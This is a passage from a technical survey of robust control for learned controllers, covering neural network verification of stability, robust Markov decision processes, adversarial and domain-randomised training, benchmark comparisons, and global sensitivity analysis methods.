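These proofs assume a linear plant. A pendulum is nonlinear because the torque from gravity varies with the sine of its angle. Matrix methods can replace the sine with a sector bound, as they do with the neurons' activation functions, but this discards more of what the designer knows. Neural network verifiers instead work with the actual sine and activation functions.

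*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this. The user combines the plant, controller and Lyapunov function into a formula F(x) that should be positive for every state x in a box, such as all combinations of angles from −2 to 2 radians and speeds from −2 to 2 radians per second. The program encloses each curve in the formula between two straight lines and uses these to derive a linear function that is never above F. A linear function on a box is lowest at a corner, so its minimum is easy to calculate. If that minimum is positive, F is positive throughout the box. Otherwise the program divides the box and repeats the calculation on each part, a procedure called *branch and bound*.

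Dividing the box helps because a shorter piece of curve is closer to a straight line. For inputs from −1 to 1, the best straight line above ReLU is (v + 1)/2, which is 0.5 too high at v = 0. Cutting the range at zero leaves two exactly straight pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

To certify a region of attraction, the program checks that every state in the box meets one of two conditions. Either V(x) is at least some level ρ, or the next state is still in the box and its V is lower by a set fraction. A system that starts in the box with V below ρ therefore stays there, and V keeps falling. Uncertainty adds dimensions to the box. For example, an input error of up to 25 percent adds one coordinate, ranging from −1 to 1, for the size and sign of the error.

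Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak compared this approach with a matrix inequality on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The motor's maximum torque is about 2 percent more than it needs to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller has eight neurons and two internal states, which give it a memory. In the first experiment, they required the gain from a torque disturbance to the pendulum's angle and speed to be at most 100, and measured the area of the region of angles and speeds where they could prove this bound.

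| Method | Area, first experiment | Time | Area, 25% input error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 2 seconds | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Branch and bound, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 9 minutes | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Branch and bound, after training the storage function | 10.8 | 36 minutes | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| Branch and bound, after training both | 12.5 | 32 minutes | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

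The final certified area in the first experiment is 78 times the area certified by the matrix inequality, and most of the improvement came from the verifier. With the controller and storage function unchanged, the verifier increased the area 51-fold, so the matrix inequality had certified only a small fraction of the region that could be certified. Training then increased the area by about another half. A search for counterexamples found none within an area of 13.1, so the proven 12.5 is probably close to the maximum for this controller and storage function.

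In the second experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues required only stability, but for any input error of up to 25 percent. The improvement shrank to a factor of 10 because the matrix method did better on this easier requirement, while verification was harder. Both methods describe the input error by the same inequality, so the verifier's advantage comes from the parts of the loop that the designer knows exactly, which here are the sine and the torque limit.

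Branch and bound needs much more computation as the number of states grows. Dividing each side of a box into 16 gives 256 boxes for two states and about a trillion for ten, although the program can often settle large boxes without dividing them so finely. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which speeds up the method by bounding how sharply the functions curve, still describes very large systems as a fundamental challenge. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues proved in *Hyperlyve* (2026) that checking a Lyapunov function made of ReLU neurons is co-NP-complete, so, like calculating μ exactly, it probably has no method that is fast in every case.

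Verifiers also usually leave out a small region around the target, because V cannot fall any further at the target itself and the strict inequality fails there. Such proofs show that the system gets close to the target, but not that it can stay there. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a project in which language models propose certificates for other programs to check, describes a 2022 proof for a learned controller that left out a circle of radius 0.1 around the target. Under that controller, the target was not a resting point, so the project had to change the problem to require a controller that could hold the system there.

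### Training controllers that can pass the test

A controller trained only for performance may be stable even if no one can find a Lyapunov function for it. In 2024 Lujie Yang and colleagues showed how to train the controller and the Lyapunov function together in *Lyapunov-stable neural control for state and output feedback*. During training, a fast search looks for states where V fails to fall, and both networks are adjusted to correct them. The search can miss violations, so α,β-CROWN is used to prove stability after training. Yang and colleagues also required V to fall only inside the region they wanted to certify, not throughout the box. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak's method for the pendulum follows the same pattern but also accounts for disturbances and model error.

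A proof of stability can still leave a controller close to the edge, so aviation authorities often require gain and phase margins. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, trained networks to have a guaranteed *disk margin*, which covers errors in gain and phase at the same time. In its symmetric form, it requires the loop to remain stable when the plant's input is multiplied by

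(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2)

for any complex number δ smaller in size than α. A real δ changes only the gain, and an imaginary δ changes only the phase. With α = 0.353, the value they used, the loop withstands gains between 0.70 and 1.43 times the expected value, phase errors of up to 20°, and some combinations of the two. This is a modest requirement, below the margins that Åström and Murray consider reasonable.

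A nonlinear controller has no frequency response to read such a margin from. The proof therefore treats δ as an unknown component with a gain below α, possibly nonlinear or varying over time, and adds the inequality for this gain bound to those for the neurons. Training alternates between reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to increase the reward, and a certification step. If the solver can't certify the new controller, it substitutes a nearby one that it can certify.

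In the test, controllers earned reward for keeping a simulated cart and the flexible rod it carried near rest with little force. Networks with no margin requirement scored about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000. The certified network, with 16 neurons, scored about 2,250, a quarter less, but still well above the score of about 1,500 for a linear controller with the same guaranteed margin.

The guarantee applies to a simpler cart than the one in the simulation. Junnarkar and colleagues certified the margin on a model with a rigid rod and two states, but trained the network on the flexible version, which has four. With the usual stiffness of steel, the flexible rod resonates at about 240 rad/s, where it responds roughly thirty times as strongly as the rigid model predicts. That error is far outside the disk, so the proof does not extend to the flexible cart. The evidence that the controller works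 there comes from simulation.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that a network can outperform linear control in at least one case. Their plant is x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u, with starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a control u that cannot exceed 1 in size. A linear controller must keep its gain at 1 or below to respect the limit. A network of two ReLU neurons can use a gain of 1.5 for small errors and level off at the limit for large ones, which reduces the average total of x² by at least 13 percent. This network is identical to a proportional controller with its output clipped at 1, so the advantage comes from the clipping and does not depend on learning.

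### The largest certified loops

Network size and plant size limit stability proofs separately, and researchers have raised the limit on network size much more than the limit on plant size.

| Loop | Plant | Neurons in the controller | Uncertainty covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up plant (Wang and colleagues) | 5 states, linear | 250,000 | Unmodelled dynamics |
| Spacecraft docking (Wang and colleagues) | 4 states, linear | 514, plus a linear controller | 5% thrust error |
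| Cart with rigid rod (Junnarkar and colleagues) | 2 states, linear | 16 | Disk margin |
| Pendulum (Junnarkar and colleagues) | 2 states, nonlinear | 8 | 25% input error |
| Two-link robot arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 states, nonlinear | 256 | None |

The work grows quickly with a nonlinear plant such as the robot arm. Yarbrough and colleagues use a Lyapunov function made of ReLU neurons, which divides the space of states into regions with flat sides. The function is linear within each region, so checking the corners is enough to show that it is positive, and only the plant and controller need branch and bound. They add any violations to the training data as new examples. For a pendulum with a small neural controller, the whole process took 11 seconds, while three competing tools needed between 5 and 12 minutes. The robot arm took 53 minutes, and none of the competing tools completed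 a proof. The proof covers only joint angles within 22.5° of the target and assumes that the equations of the arm are exact.

Dividing the network into regions is not the main obstacle, since the same software listed all 6.4 million regions of a larger network with eight inputs in 16 minutes, and the arm's Lyapunov function had only about 3,000. The number of states doesn't reliably predict the difficulty, because the software certified a ten-state epidemic model with no controller in 77 seconds.

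The largest nonlinear plant with a learned controller in these studies is a drone with four rotors and ten states. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) needed under ten minutes of training to produce a controller for it that was verified over a ten-dimensional region. They prove *contraction*, which means that any two paths of the system get closer together under a measure of distance that a second network learns. Their test covers a whole box of states by checking the 2ⁿ corners of a set of matrices, where n is the number of states. The drone requires 1,024 checks, but each additional state doubles the number, so a plant with thirty states would need about a billion.

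Some tests simplify the plant to make verification easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, but a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone replaces its equations. A stability proof for that loop applies only to the network model. To extend it to the drone, an engineer would need to bound the difference between the model and the drone and include that difference in the uncertainty set.

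## Training a policy against the worst case

Designers use stability proofs to check a controller after training, so far mostly for plants with only a few states. They can also build the uncertainty set into training by rewarding the policy for its performance under the worst member of the set. This seldom produces a certificate when the policy is a neural network, but designers can apply it to robots and tasks far too large for a verifier. The mathematics comes from decision problems small enough to solve exactly.

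### Robust Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At each step the policy observes the state s, chooses an action a and collects a reward r(s, a). The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A reward t steps ahead counts βᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor β is below 1. If V(s) is the most that any policy can expect to collect from state s onwards, then

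V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the *Bellman equation*. To solve it, a computer guesses V, calculates the right side, and uses the result as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by β or less, so with β = 0.9 the error falls below 1 percent of its initial size after 44 rounds.

The probabilities usually come from data or a simulator, and they may be wrong. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the theory of the *robust MDP*. Each pair of state and action now has an uncertainty set U(s, a) of possible probabilities, and an imaginary opponent, which researchers call *nature*, picks the worst of them. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the robust Bellman equation, which in the same notation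 is

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β min Σ P(s′) V(s′) ],

where the minimum is over all P in U(s, a). Repeated guessing solves this equation too, and the error shrinks at the same rate.

A common uncertainty set limits the *total variation distance* from the nominal probabilities, so at most a share ρ of the probability can move from some next states to others. In the worst case, it moves from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one.

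Suppose a safe action gives an immediate reward of 0.7, while a risky action gives a reward of 1 with a nominal probability of 0.9 and otherwise nothing. In the worst case, probability ρ shifts from success to failure, so the risky action has an expected reward of 0.9 − ρ. The robust policy chooses the risky action if ρ is below 0.2 and the safe action if ρ is above 0.2. When the nominal model is right, choosing the safe action lowers the expected reward per decision by 0.2, from 0.9 to 0.7.

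The switching point also depends on which outcomes nature may interfere with. In this example, nature cannot change the 0.7. Suppose instead that the safe action leads to a state worth 0.7, and nature may divert a share ρ of those moves to a state worth nothing. The safe action is then worth 0.7(1 − ρ), and the robust policy keeps taking the risk until ρ reaches two thirds. A designer who applies the same ρ everywhere because it looks even-handed may therefore get a policy that takes more risk than if they had considered which outcomes are really uncertain.

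### Why nature chooses separately in each state

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case independently for each state and action. This independence assumption is called *rectangularity*, because any permitted choice in one state can be combined with any permitted choice in another, just as any x-coordinate in a rectangle can be paired with any y-coordinate.

Rectangularity can make the worst case worse than anything that could happen. Suppose a drone flies east to a customer and back while the wind blows steadily from either the east or the west. The drone completes a leg with probability 0.7 against the wind and 0.95 with the wind behind it. The round trip therefore succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 in either wind. A rectangular set allows the wind to reverse between legs, so in the worst case the drone flies both legs against the wind and succeeds with probability 0.7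 × 0.7 = 0.49. If a successful trip is worth 1 and staying on the ground is worth 0.6, the robust policy cancels the trip even though its expected value is 0.665 in either wind.

The assumption is hard to avoid because the Bellman equation works backwards, one state at a time. To value the return leg, the computer needs only the worst wind for that leg. Without rectangularity, it would also have to keep track of which wind it had assumed on the way out, and with many states there are too many combinations to handle. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, note that even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets, and that any method based on the robust Bellman equation in effect solves a rectangular problem. A designer who writes down the realistic set of two steady winds and then applies the equation will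 still get 0.49.

Some sets are less pessimistic. In one version, nature must choose the transitions for all the actions in a state together, before the policy picks an action. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses another version for large problems, in which every transition is a blend of a limited number of shared patterns and nature can alter only the patterns.

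Gu and colleagues also study a version that replaces the limit on nature with a penalty. Each unit of probability that nature moves adds c to the policy's total. In the first example, nature therefore moves everything when c is below 1 and nothing when c is above 1. The risky action is worth 0.9c in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so the policy takes it whenever c exceeds 0.78.

### From worst-case disturbances to trained adversaries

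H-infinity design also penalizes the opponent's disturbance w, through the term γ²w² in the total x² + u² − γ²w². *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) treats this game and ordinary optimal control as two extremes of one problem. The solution is the linear quadratic regulator when there is random noise and no opponent, and the H-infinity controller when there is an opponent of limited average power and no noise. Problems with both noise and an opponent lie in between.

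For the car with dx/dt = u + w and u = −kx, the linear quadratic regulator had k = 1 and a gain of 1.41. Suppose the designer sets γ to 1.2 to limit the gain to that value. Solving the game gives k = 1.81 for the controller and w = 1.26x for the opponent, which pushes the car away from its course harder the further it has strayed. The error still dies out, at a rate of 0.55 per second. With no disturbance, the robust controller's total cost is 18 percent higher than the regulator's.

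*Robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains neural networks to play both sides of such a game. One network, the policy, controls a simulated robot. The other, the adversary, applies limited forces to the robot, for example at its feet, and learns to minimize the policy's reward. The two networks train in turns. Because the adversary adapts, the policy trains mostly on the disturbances it currently handles worst, and the designer doesn't have to list them in advance.

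Training the policy and the adversary in turns, as is usual, can fail even on linear problems that engineers have known how to solve for decades. Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar found in 2020 that this method can learn a policy that makes the system unstable if the initial policy is not already robustly stable against the adversary.

In the car example, the trouble starts if training begins from the regulator, k = 1, which is the best policy when there is no adversary. The adversary can choose w = 1.1x, so that dx/dt = 0.1x and the error grows without limit. Its reward at each moment is (1 + 1 − 1.44 × 1.21)x², or about 0.26x², after subtracting the penalty on its force. Its total reward is therefore infinite, and it has no best strategy to learn. The policy could still recover on its next turn by raising k, provided the learning algorithm could learn from training runs in which the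 error grows this way, but recovery is not guaranteed in systems with more states.

Zhang, Hu and Başar address this by starting with a policy that already keeps the gain below γ and letting the adversary finish learning before each change to the policy. They proved that this method reaches the optimal solution and stays stable throughout. The proof covers linear systems, where engineers can calculate the initial policy's gain. They usually can't do that calculation for a neural network controlling a walking robot.

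### Training for the average instead

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy without an opponent. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws the friction, masses and other parameters at random from chosen ranges, and the policy learns to do well on average over the draws. Doing well on average can require different decisions from doing well in the worst case, although a Stanford lecture on robot learning (2026) sums up domain randomisation as "Essentially, robust control!"

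In the safe-or-risky example, suppose the shift in each run is equally likely to be anything from zero to ρ. The risky action is then worth 0.9 − ρ/2 on average, so the policy gives it up only at ρ = 0.4 instead of 0.2. At ρ = 0.3, the policy takes the risky action, which is worth 0.75 on average and 0.6 in the worst case. The policy's choice also depends on how the shift is distributed. If one run in ten has the full shift and the others have none, the average is 0.9 − 0.1ρ, and the policy always takes the risky action.

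This dependence on the distribution is one of Recht's main objections. He argues in *Reticulating Splines* that nobody knows what the right distribution of friction coefficients is, or even what it means to sample one. He regards randomisation as a variant of *dual control*, which has minimised expected cost over uncertain parameters since the 1960s. One way around the problem is to have the simulator search for settings that make the robot fail and train more on those. This brings back the worst case, and with it the conservative policies that make people dislike robust control.

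Recht thinks neither approach removes the need for real trials, because a policy can learn to exploit quirks of the simulator that are absent from the real world. In practice, he writes, engineers deploy the robot, find out what went wrong, add it to the simulator and train again. He argues in *At least it's an ethos?* that "real robustness gets added in with engineering expertise". This is a fair account of how engineers discover departures they had not thought of, but the choice between average and worst case still determines how a policy handles the departures they have listed.

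The evidence for randomisation comes mostly from robotics. Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 to train a vision network in simulation for use in the real world. Others have since used it for drone racing and for a robot hand that handles a Rubik's Cube. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a dominant way to move policies from simulation to hardware. Randomisation also needs little more than a simulator and an ordinary learning algorithm, whereas worst-case design is computationally demanding even for linear systems. However, these successes do not show how large a mismatch the policies would have tolerated, or how to choose the randomisation ranges for the next robot.

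To study these questions, Fujinami and colleagues turned to linear systems, where they could compare three ways of using the same data. The first trusts the fitted model, the second minimises the worst case over all models that fit the data reasonably well, and the third minimises the average over that same collection. (Their worst case is the largest excess over the best achievable cost, not the largest cost.)

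In one of their examples, the true system is x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t) plus noise, the fitted model has 1.01 in place of 1.05, and the objective heavily penalises control effort. The best controller for the fitted model is u = −0.042x. On the real system, this controller multiplies the error by about 1.008 at each step, so the loop is unstable. If the designer instead allows the coefficient to be anything from 0.96 to 1.06, a worst-case controller must stabilise every system in that range, which includes the real one. This requires a gain above 0.06.

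A randomised controller also needs a gain above 0.06, because an unstable linear loop has an infinite cost. If even a small part of the range is unstable, the average cost is infinite too. Averaging penalises failure much less in a typical robot task, where a fall ends the run and the robot stops earning reward.

With plenty of data, randomisation did better than worst-case control. Fujinami and colleagues proved that randomisation's excess cost shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of experiments, which is the best rate any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. They also proved a 1/N rate for worst-case control, improving on the 1/√N of Dean and colleagues. But their bound for worst-case control treats every unknown parameter as if it mattered as much as the most important one, and they suspect that worst-case control really does incur the resulting extra cost.

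In 500 simulated repetitions on a system with three states, worst-case control and randomisation both stabilised the system after fewer experiments than a third method, which treated the model as correct. With more data, randomisation overtook worst-case control and caught up with the third method. The theory explains the advantage of worst-case control with little data, but Fujinami and colleagues could not prove the same for randomisation. Their analysis also assumes that the real system is somewhere in the sampled range. This is often false for robots, because simulators leave out effects such as air currents.

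### How much data robustness takes

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that learning a robust policy can take more or less data than learning an ordinary one, depending on the shape of the uncertainty set. They assumed a simulator that can generate transitions from any state and action on request, and asked how many transitions it takes to find a policy within ε of the best.

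Let H = 1/(1 − β), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. For n states and m actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the answers are:

| Uncertainty set | Transitions needed |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | nmH³/ε² |
| Total variation distance up to ρ | nmH²/ε² times the smaller of H and 1/ρ |
| Chi-squared divergence up to about 1 | nmH⁴/ε² |

With H = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the robust problem takes about a twentieth as much data as the ordinary one. With the chi-squared set, it takes about a hundred times as much as the ordinary one.

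Total variation makes learning easier because nature can send the system to the worst state with probability ρ at every step. A good state is then an advantage for only about 1/ρ steps, or five here, so errors in the estimated probabilities have less time to add up.

Chi-squared divergence adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the nominal probability. If an action fails with nominal probability p, a divergence of up to σ lets that probability rise by as much as √(σp(1 − p)). For σ = 1, a failure probability of one in a million can rise to about one in a thousand. The value of the robust policy therefore depends on events that occur only about once in a million nominal samples. A total variation set adds the same ρ to the probability of failure whether p is one in a million or one in a billion, so the exact value of p hardly matters.

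Learning may be much harder when the learner cannot request transitions from any state it chooses and has to reach each state by acting in the training environment. Suppose a robot reaches a certain ledge only if it slips twenty times in a row, and each slip has an even chance. This happens about once in a million training runs, so the robot learns almost nothing about the ledge. Ordinarily that would not matter, but if the real floor makes each slip 97 percent likely, the robot will reach the ledge in more than half of its runs. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure the difficulty by the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state after a permitted shift and how often it does so in training. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, they prove that the amount of data needed must grow with this ratio, and that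 in the hardest problems it grows exponentially. In the example, each extra slip on the way to the ledge doubles the number of training runs needed to see it.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that precise results like these exist only for relatively basic settings. Most assume a finite list of states. Li and colleagues have extended robust MDPs to continuous states by letting nature mix a few complete simulators, such as one for each demand season in a supply chain. Their method needs four times as many samples to halve the error, which is also the best possible rate for ordinary learning.

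### How the methods compare in practice

Researchers have usually tested each robust method on its own tasks and kinds of shift, so the published results are hard to compare. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 robust methods and 6 ordinary ones into one library. Its main comparison covers 14 of the robust methods and all 6 ordinary ones on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Most of the policies were trained under normal conditions, then tested under 220 altered conditions without further learning. In the walking tasks, for example, gravity, body size or motor strength differed from normal by 10 percent at the mildest of four levels and by 40 percent at the harshest. A score of 0 usually corresponds to a policy that acts at random, and 100 to an expert or a similar reference.

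On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the ordinary methods at the mildest level of shift and 5.1 points more at the harshest. Both groups got much worse as the shifts grew, and the robust methods' lead shrank under the large shifts, where a user would need it most.

Part of that lead comes from the underlying learning algorithms, because some robust methods build on stronger ones than others. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared robust methods with the ordinary algorithms they build on, where the library has a matching version. *Online* methods learn by acting in the simulator, and *offline* methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

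| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | 95% interval | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered environment (adversarial forces, randomisation) | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 |
| Online, altered learning (such as adversarial sensor errors) | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 |
| Offline, altered learning | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 |
| Offline, generated future paths | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 |
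| Offline, altered data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 |

The online methods clearly helped, while two of the three offline types showed no reliable gain. But the online figures may somewhat overstate the gains, because two of the three methods in the second row trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base algorithm. In the walking tasks, the randomised policies also trained on changes of up to 10 percent in gravity, body size and motor strength, so the mildest level was within the range they had trained on.

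The best method depended on the type of shift. Tests on a simulated one-legged hopper covered sensor errors, altered commands, changed dynamics and delays. Among the online methods, domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions, although its training included no delays. Training against an adversary that falsifies the sensor readings did best under sensor errors, and also under altered commands, which it was not designed for. A method's stated purpose is therefore only a rough guide to where it will help.

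Even the strongest methods did poorly when several conditions changed at once. Chen and colleagues tested the hopper with altered friction, masses and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy motors and a delay of one or two control steps, all in the same run. The best online and the best offline policy both fell below half of their normal scores. Delay alone lowered the score by about two thirds, since a hopper that corrects its balance too late falls over. On a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, altered dynamics lowered the score most, followed by moving the goal, which lowered it by about a quarter.

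All 220 conditions in the main comparison depart from normal, so the averages do not measure how much performance a robust policy gives up when nothing has changed. That loss depends on the problem and on how much protection the designer asks for. It was 18 percent in the car example, and about a quarter of the reward for the network that Junnarkar and colleagues trained to have a guaranteed margin.

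Robust performance also does not imply safety. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer under friction, masses and delays outside its training range, while keeping the strain on its joints within a budget. A policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded about 99.6 percent of the time but exceeded the budget in every run. A second method also used randomisation, but it treated the budget as a constraint and added a penalty wherever its randomised simulators predicted different next states. It succeeded equally often and kept to the budget in 84 percent of runs.

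## Sensitivity analysis: finding which conditions matter

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, delay alone reduced the simulated hopper's score by about two thirds, so an engineer with time to fix only one problem would probably start with delay. Sensitivity analysis helps with such choices by dividing the uncertainty in a model's result among its inputs.

Suppose a simulation calculates the stopping distance of a delivery vehicle. The distance depends on the road's grip and is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 50 metres, but on one trip in 10,000 a brake fault adds 30 metres. An *uncertainty analysis* describes the spread of the results. Here the average is 40 metres, and 95 percent of stops take less than 49. A sensitivity analysis attributes 99.7 percent of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) to the road and 0.3 percent to the fault. A worst-case guarantee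 gives a limit that no combination of these conditions exceeds, here 80 metres. All three results are correct, but an engineer who saw only the sensitivity analysis might ignore the brakes.

### Derivatives and one-at-a-time changes

The sensitivity measure that takes the least computation is the derivative, the change in output per unit change in one input, starting from a baseline. Estimating it for k inputs takes k + 1 runs of the model. The sensitivity function in control theory is a derivative of this kind, with both changes expressed as percentages. Derivatives are reliable only close to the baseline. For Black's amplifier at A = 1,000, the derivative predicts that halving A will lower the closed-loop gain by 0.5 percent, but the gain actually falls by 1 percent.

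Modellers often set each input in turn to its lowest and highest plausible values while holding the others at the baseline. With ten inputs, this takes 21 runs, including the baseline. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the one input that changed. If the model is linear, these runs are enough to calculate the effect of changing any combination of inputs.

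It can fail completely when inputs act together. Take

Y = X₁ · X₂,

with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a baseline of zero for each. Moving X₁ alone leaves Y at zero because X₂ is zero, and moving X₂ alone does the same. All five runs return zero, and the analyst concludes that neither input matters, although Y can be anything from −1 to 1. Tests of one channel at a time missed the spinning satellite's instability for the same reason. A baseline of 0.5 for both inputs would reveal an effect, but its size would depend on the choice of baseline.

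Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, make a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. If the inputs are scaled so that their possible combinations fill a cube with sides of length 1 and the baseline at its centre, one-at-a-time runs are never more than half a unit from the centre. They therefore all lie in the ball that just touches the cube's faces. This ball fills 52 percent of the cube when there are three inputs, but 0.25 percent when there are ten. Even inside the ball, the ten-input runs lie only along ten lines. Saltelli calls this "a state of total blindness" about what the model does when all its inputs can vary.

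The percentage exaggerates the contrast, because no practical number of runs can fill a ten-dimensional cube. Halving each input's range divides the cube into 1,024 compartments, and a thousand runs scattered at random would leave many of them empty. More importantly, scattered runs change several inputs together, which one-at-a-time runs never do. Averages over scattered runs also become more accurate as the number of runs grows, even with many inputs.

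### An audit of published analyses

One-at-a-time analysis is still common in influential work. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 across 19 fields. They found that 41 percent used a *global* method, which varies inputs together or repeats the one-at-a-time steps from many baselines. Another 34 percent changed one factor at a time from a single baseline. In the remaining 25 percent, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. That last group includes 24 papers with only an uncertainty analysis, which economists in particular often call a sensitivity analysis. Only 7 percent of the 280 papers used a clearly linear model.

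The audit's abstract gives a higher figure for poor practice, 42 percent. It seems to come from the counts by field in Saltelli and colleagues' 2017 preprint, which add up to 215 one-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones. Those totals exclude the unclear cases, and papers are counted once for every field they belong to.

Saltelli and colleagues classified the methods but did not repeat the analyses, so nobody knows how many of the published rankings would change. Their counts therefore don't fully support the word "false" in the title. They suggest several reasons for the habit, including a lack of statistical training and the copying of highly cited papers. Another is that sponsors may not welcome a global analysis, because varying all the inputs of a cost-benefit study at once can produce results ranging from a large loss to a large gain.

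### Morris's elementary effects

In Morris's method, from *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991), each one-at-a-time step gives an *elementary effect*,

dᵢ = [f(x with xᵢ raised by Δ) − f(x)]/Δ,

where f is the model and Δ is a fixed step. The steps form paths that begin at random points. After changing one input, the analyst leaves it at its new value and changes the next, so a path through all k inputs takes k + 1 runs. CEA's *The Morris screening method*, a guide from the French atomic energy commission, puts the usual number of paths at between five and ten. For ten inputs, that is 55 to 110 runs.

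The analyst then compares each input's effects across all the paths. If they are all zero, the input probably doesn't matter. If they are all the same, its effect is linear and independent of the other inputs. If they vary, the effect is curved or depends on other inputs, but the method cannot show which.

In the product example, the elementary effect of X₁ equals X₂ for any step size. Its average over many starting points is zero because positive and negative effects cancel. But its standard deviation is 0.58 and its average absolute value is 0.5, and either is enough to show that X₁ matters. To avoid this cancellation, analysts now usually rank inputs by the average absolute value of their effects.

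### First-order and total indices

Morris's method gives a ranking, while Sobol's indices give shares of the variance. The *first-order index* of input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance, as Xᵢ changes, of the average of Y over all the other inputs with Xᵢ held fixed. Sᵢ is the share of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if the true value of Xᵢ were known, so it helps an engineer decide which inputs to measure more accurately.

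The *total index* is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The total-effect index Tᵢ is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew the true value of every input except Xᵢ. It includes the input's own effect and all its *interactions*, the effects it has only in combination with other inputs. If Tᵢ is zero, the analyst can fix Xᵢ at any plausible value and leave it out of the study.

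For Y = X₁ · X₂, each input has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/3, so Var(Y) = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. With X₁ fixed at any value, the average of Y is zero because the average of X₂ is zero. S₁ is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is S₂. With X₂ fixed, the variance of Y is X₂²/3, which averages 1/9 over all values of X₂. This equals Var(Y), so the total index of X₁ is 1, and by symmetry so is that of X₂. Learning either input alone does not reduce the expected variance of Y, but learning the other as well removes all the variance that remains.

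When the inputs are independent, the variance divides exactly into a part for each input, each pair, each group of three, and so on. The first-order indices leave out interactions, so they add up to 1 or less. The total indices add up to 1 or more because they count each interaction once for every input involved. In the product example, the sums are 0 and 2. Ten inputs give 1,023 parts (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022, *sensobol*), so analysts usually calculate only the first-order and total indices.

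### The sampling scheme and its cost

The standard scheme starts with two tables of random inputs, A and B. Each has N rows, one for each run of the model, and k columns, one for each input. For every input i, the analyst makes a copy of A and replaces column i with the same column from B. That gives k + 2 tables in all, and the model has to run on every row of each, so the cost is

N(k + 2) runs.

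A row in A and the corresponding row in copy i differ only in input i, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance that remains when everything except Xᵢ is known. Dividing by Var(Y) gives Tᵢ. A row in B and the corresponding row in copy i share only input i, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance that remains when only Xᵢ is known. Dividing that by Var(Y) and subtracting the result from 1 gives Sᵢ.

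For ten inputs and N = 1,000, the scheme takes 12,000 runs. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026) reports 20,000 runs for a satellite design with 18 uncertain inputs. That many runs is practical when each takes a second. If a simulation has forty inputs and each run takes an hour, the scheme's 42,000 runs would take almost five years on one computer, while ten of Morris's paths would take 17 days.

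Analysts can reduce the computation needed by fitting an *emulator*, a fast statistical model, to a limited number of simulation runs and then using it in place of the simulation. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) tests this and several other methods on one ten-input model that predicts the stress in a material under strain.

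| Method | Runs of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening design (a planned set of combinations) | 25 | Input 6 matters most, then 3 and 7; 6 interacts with both |
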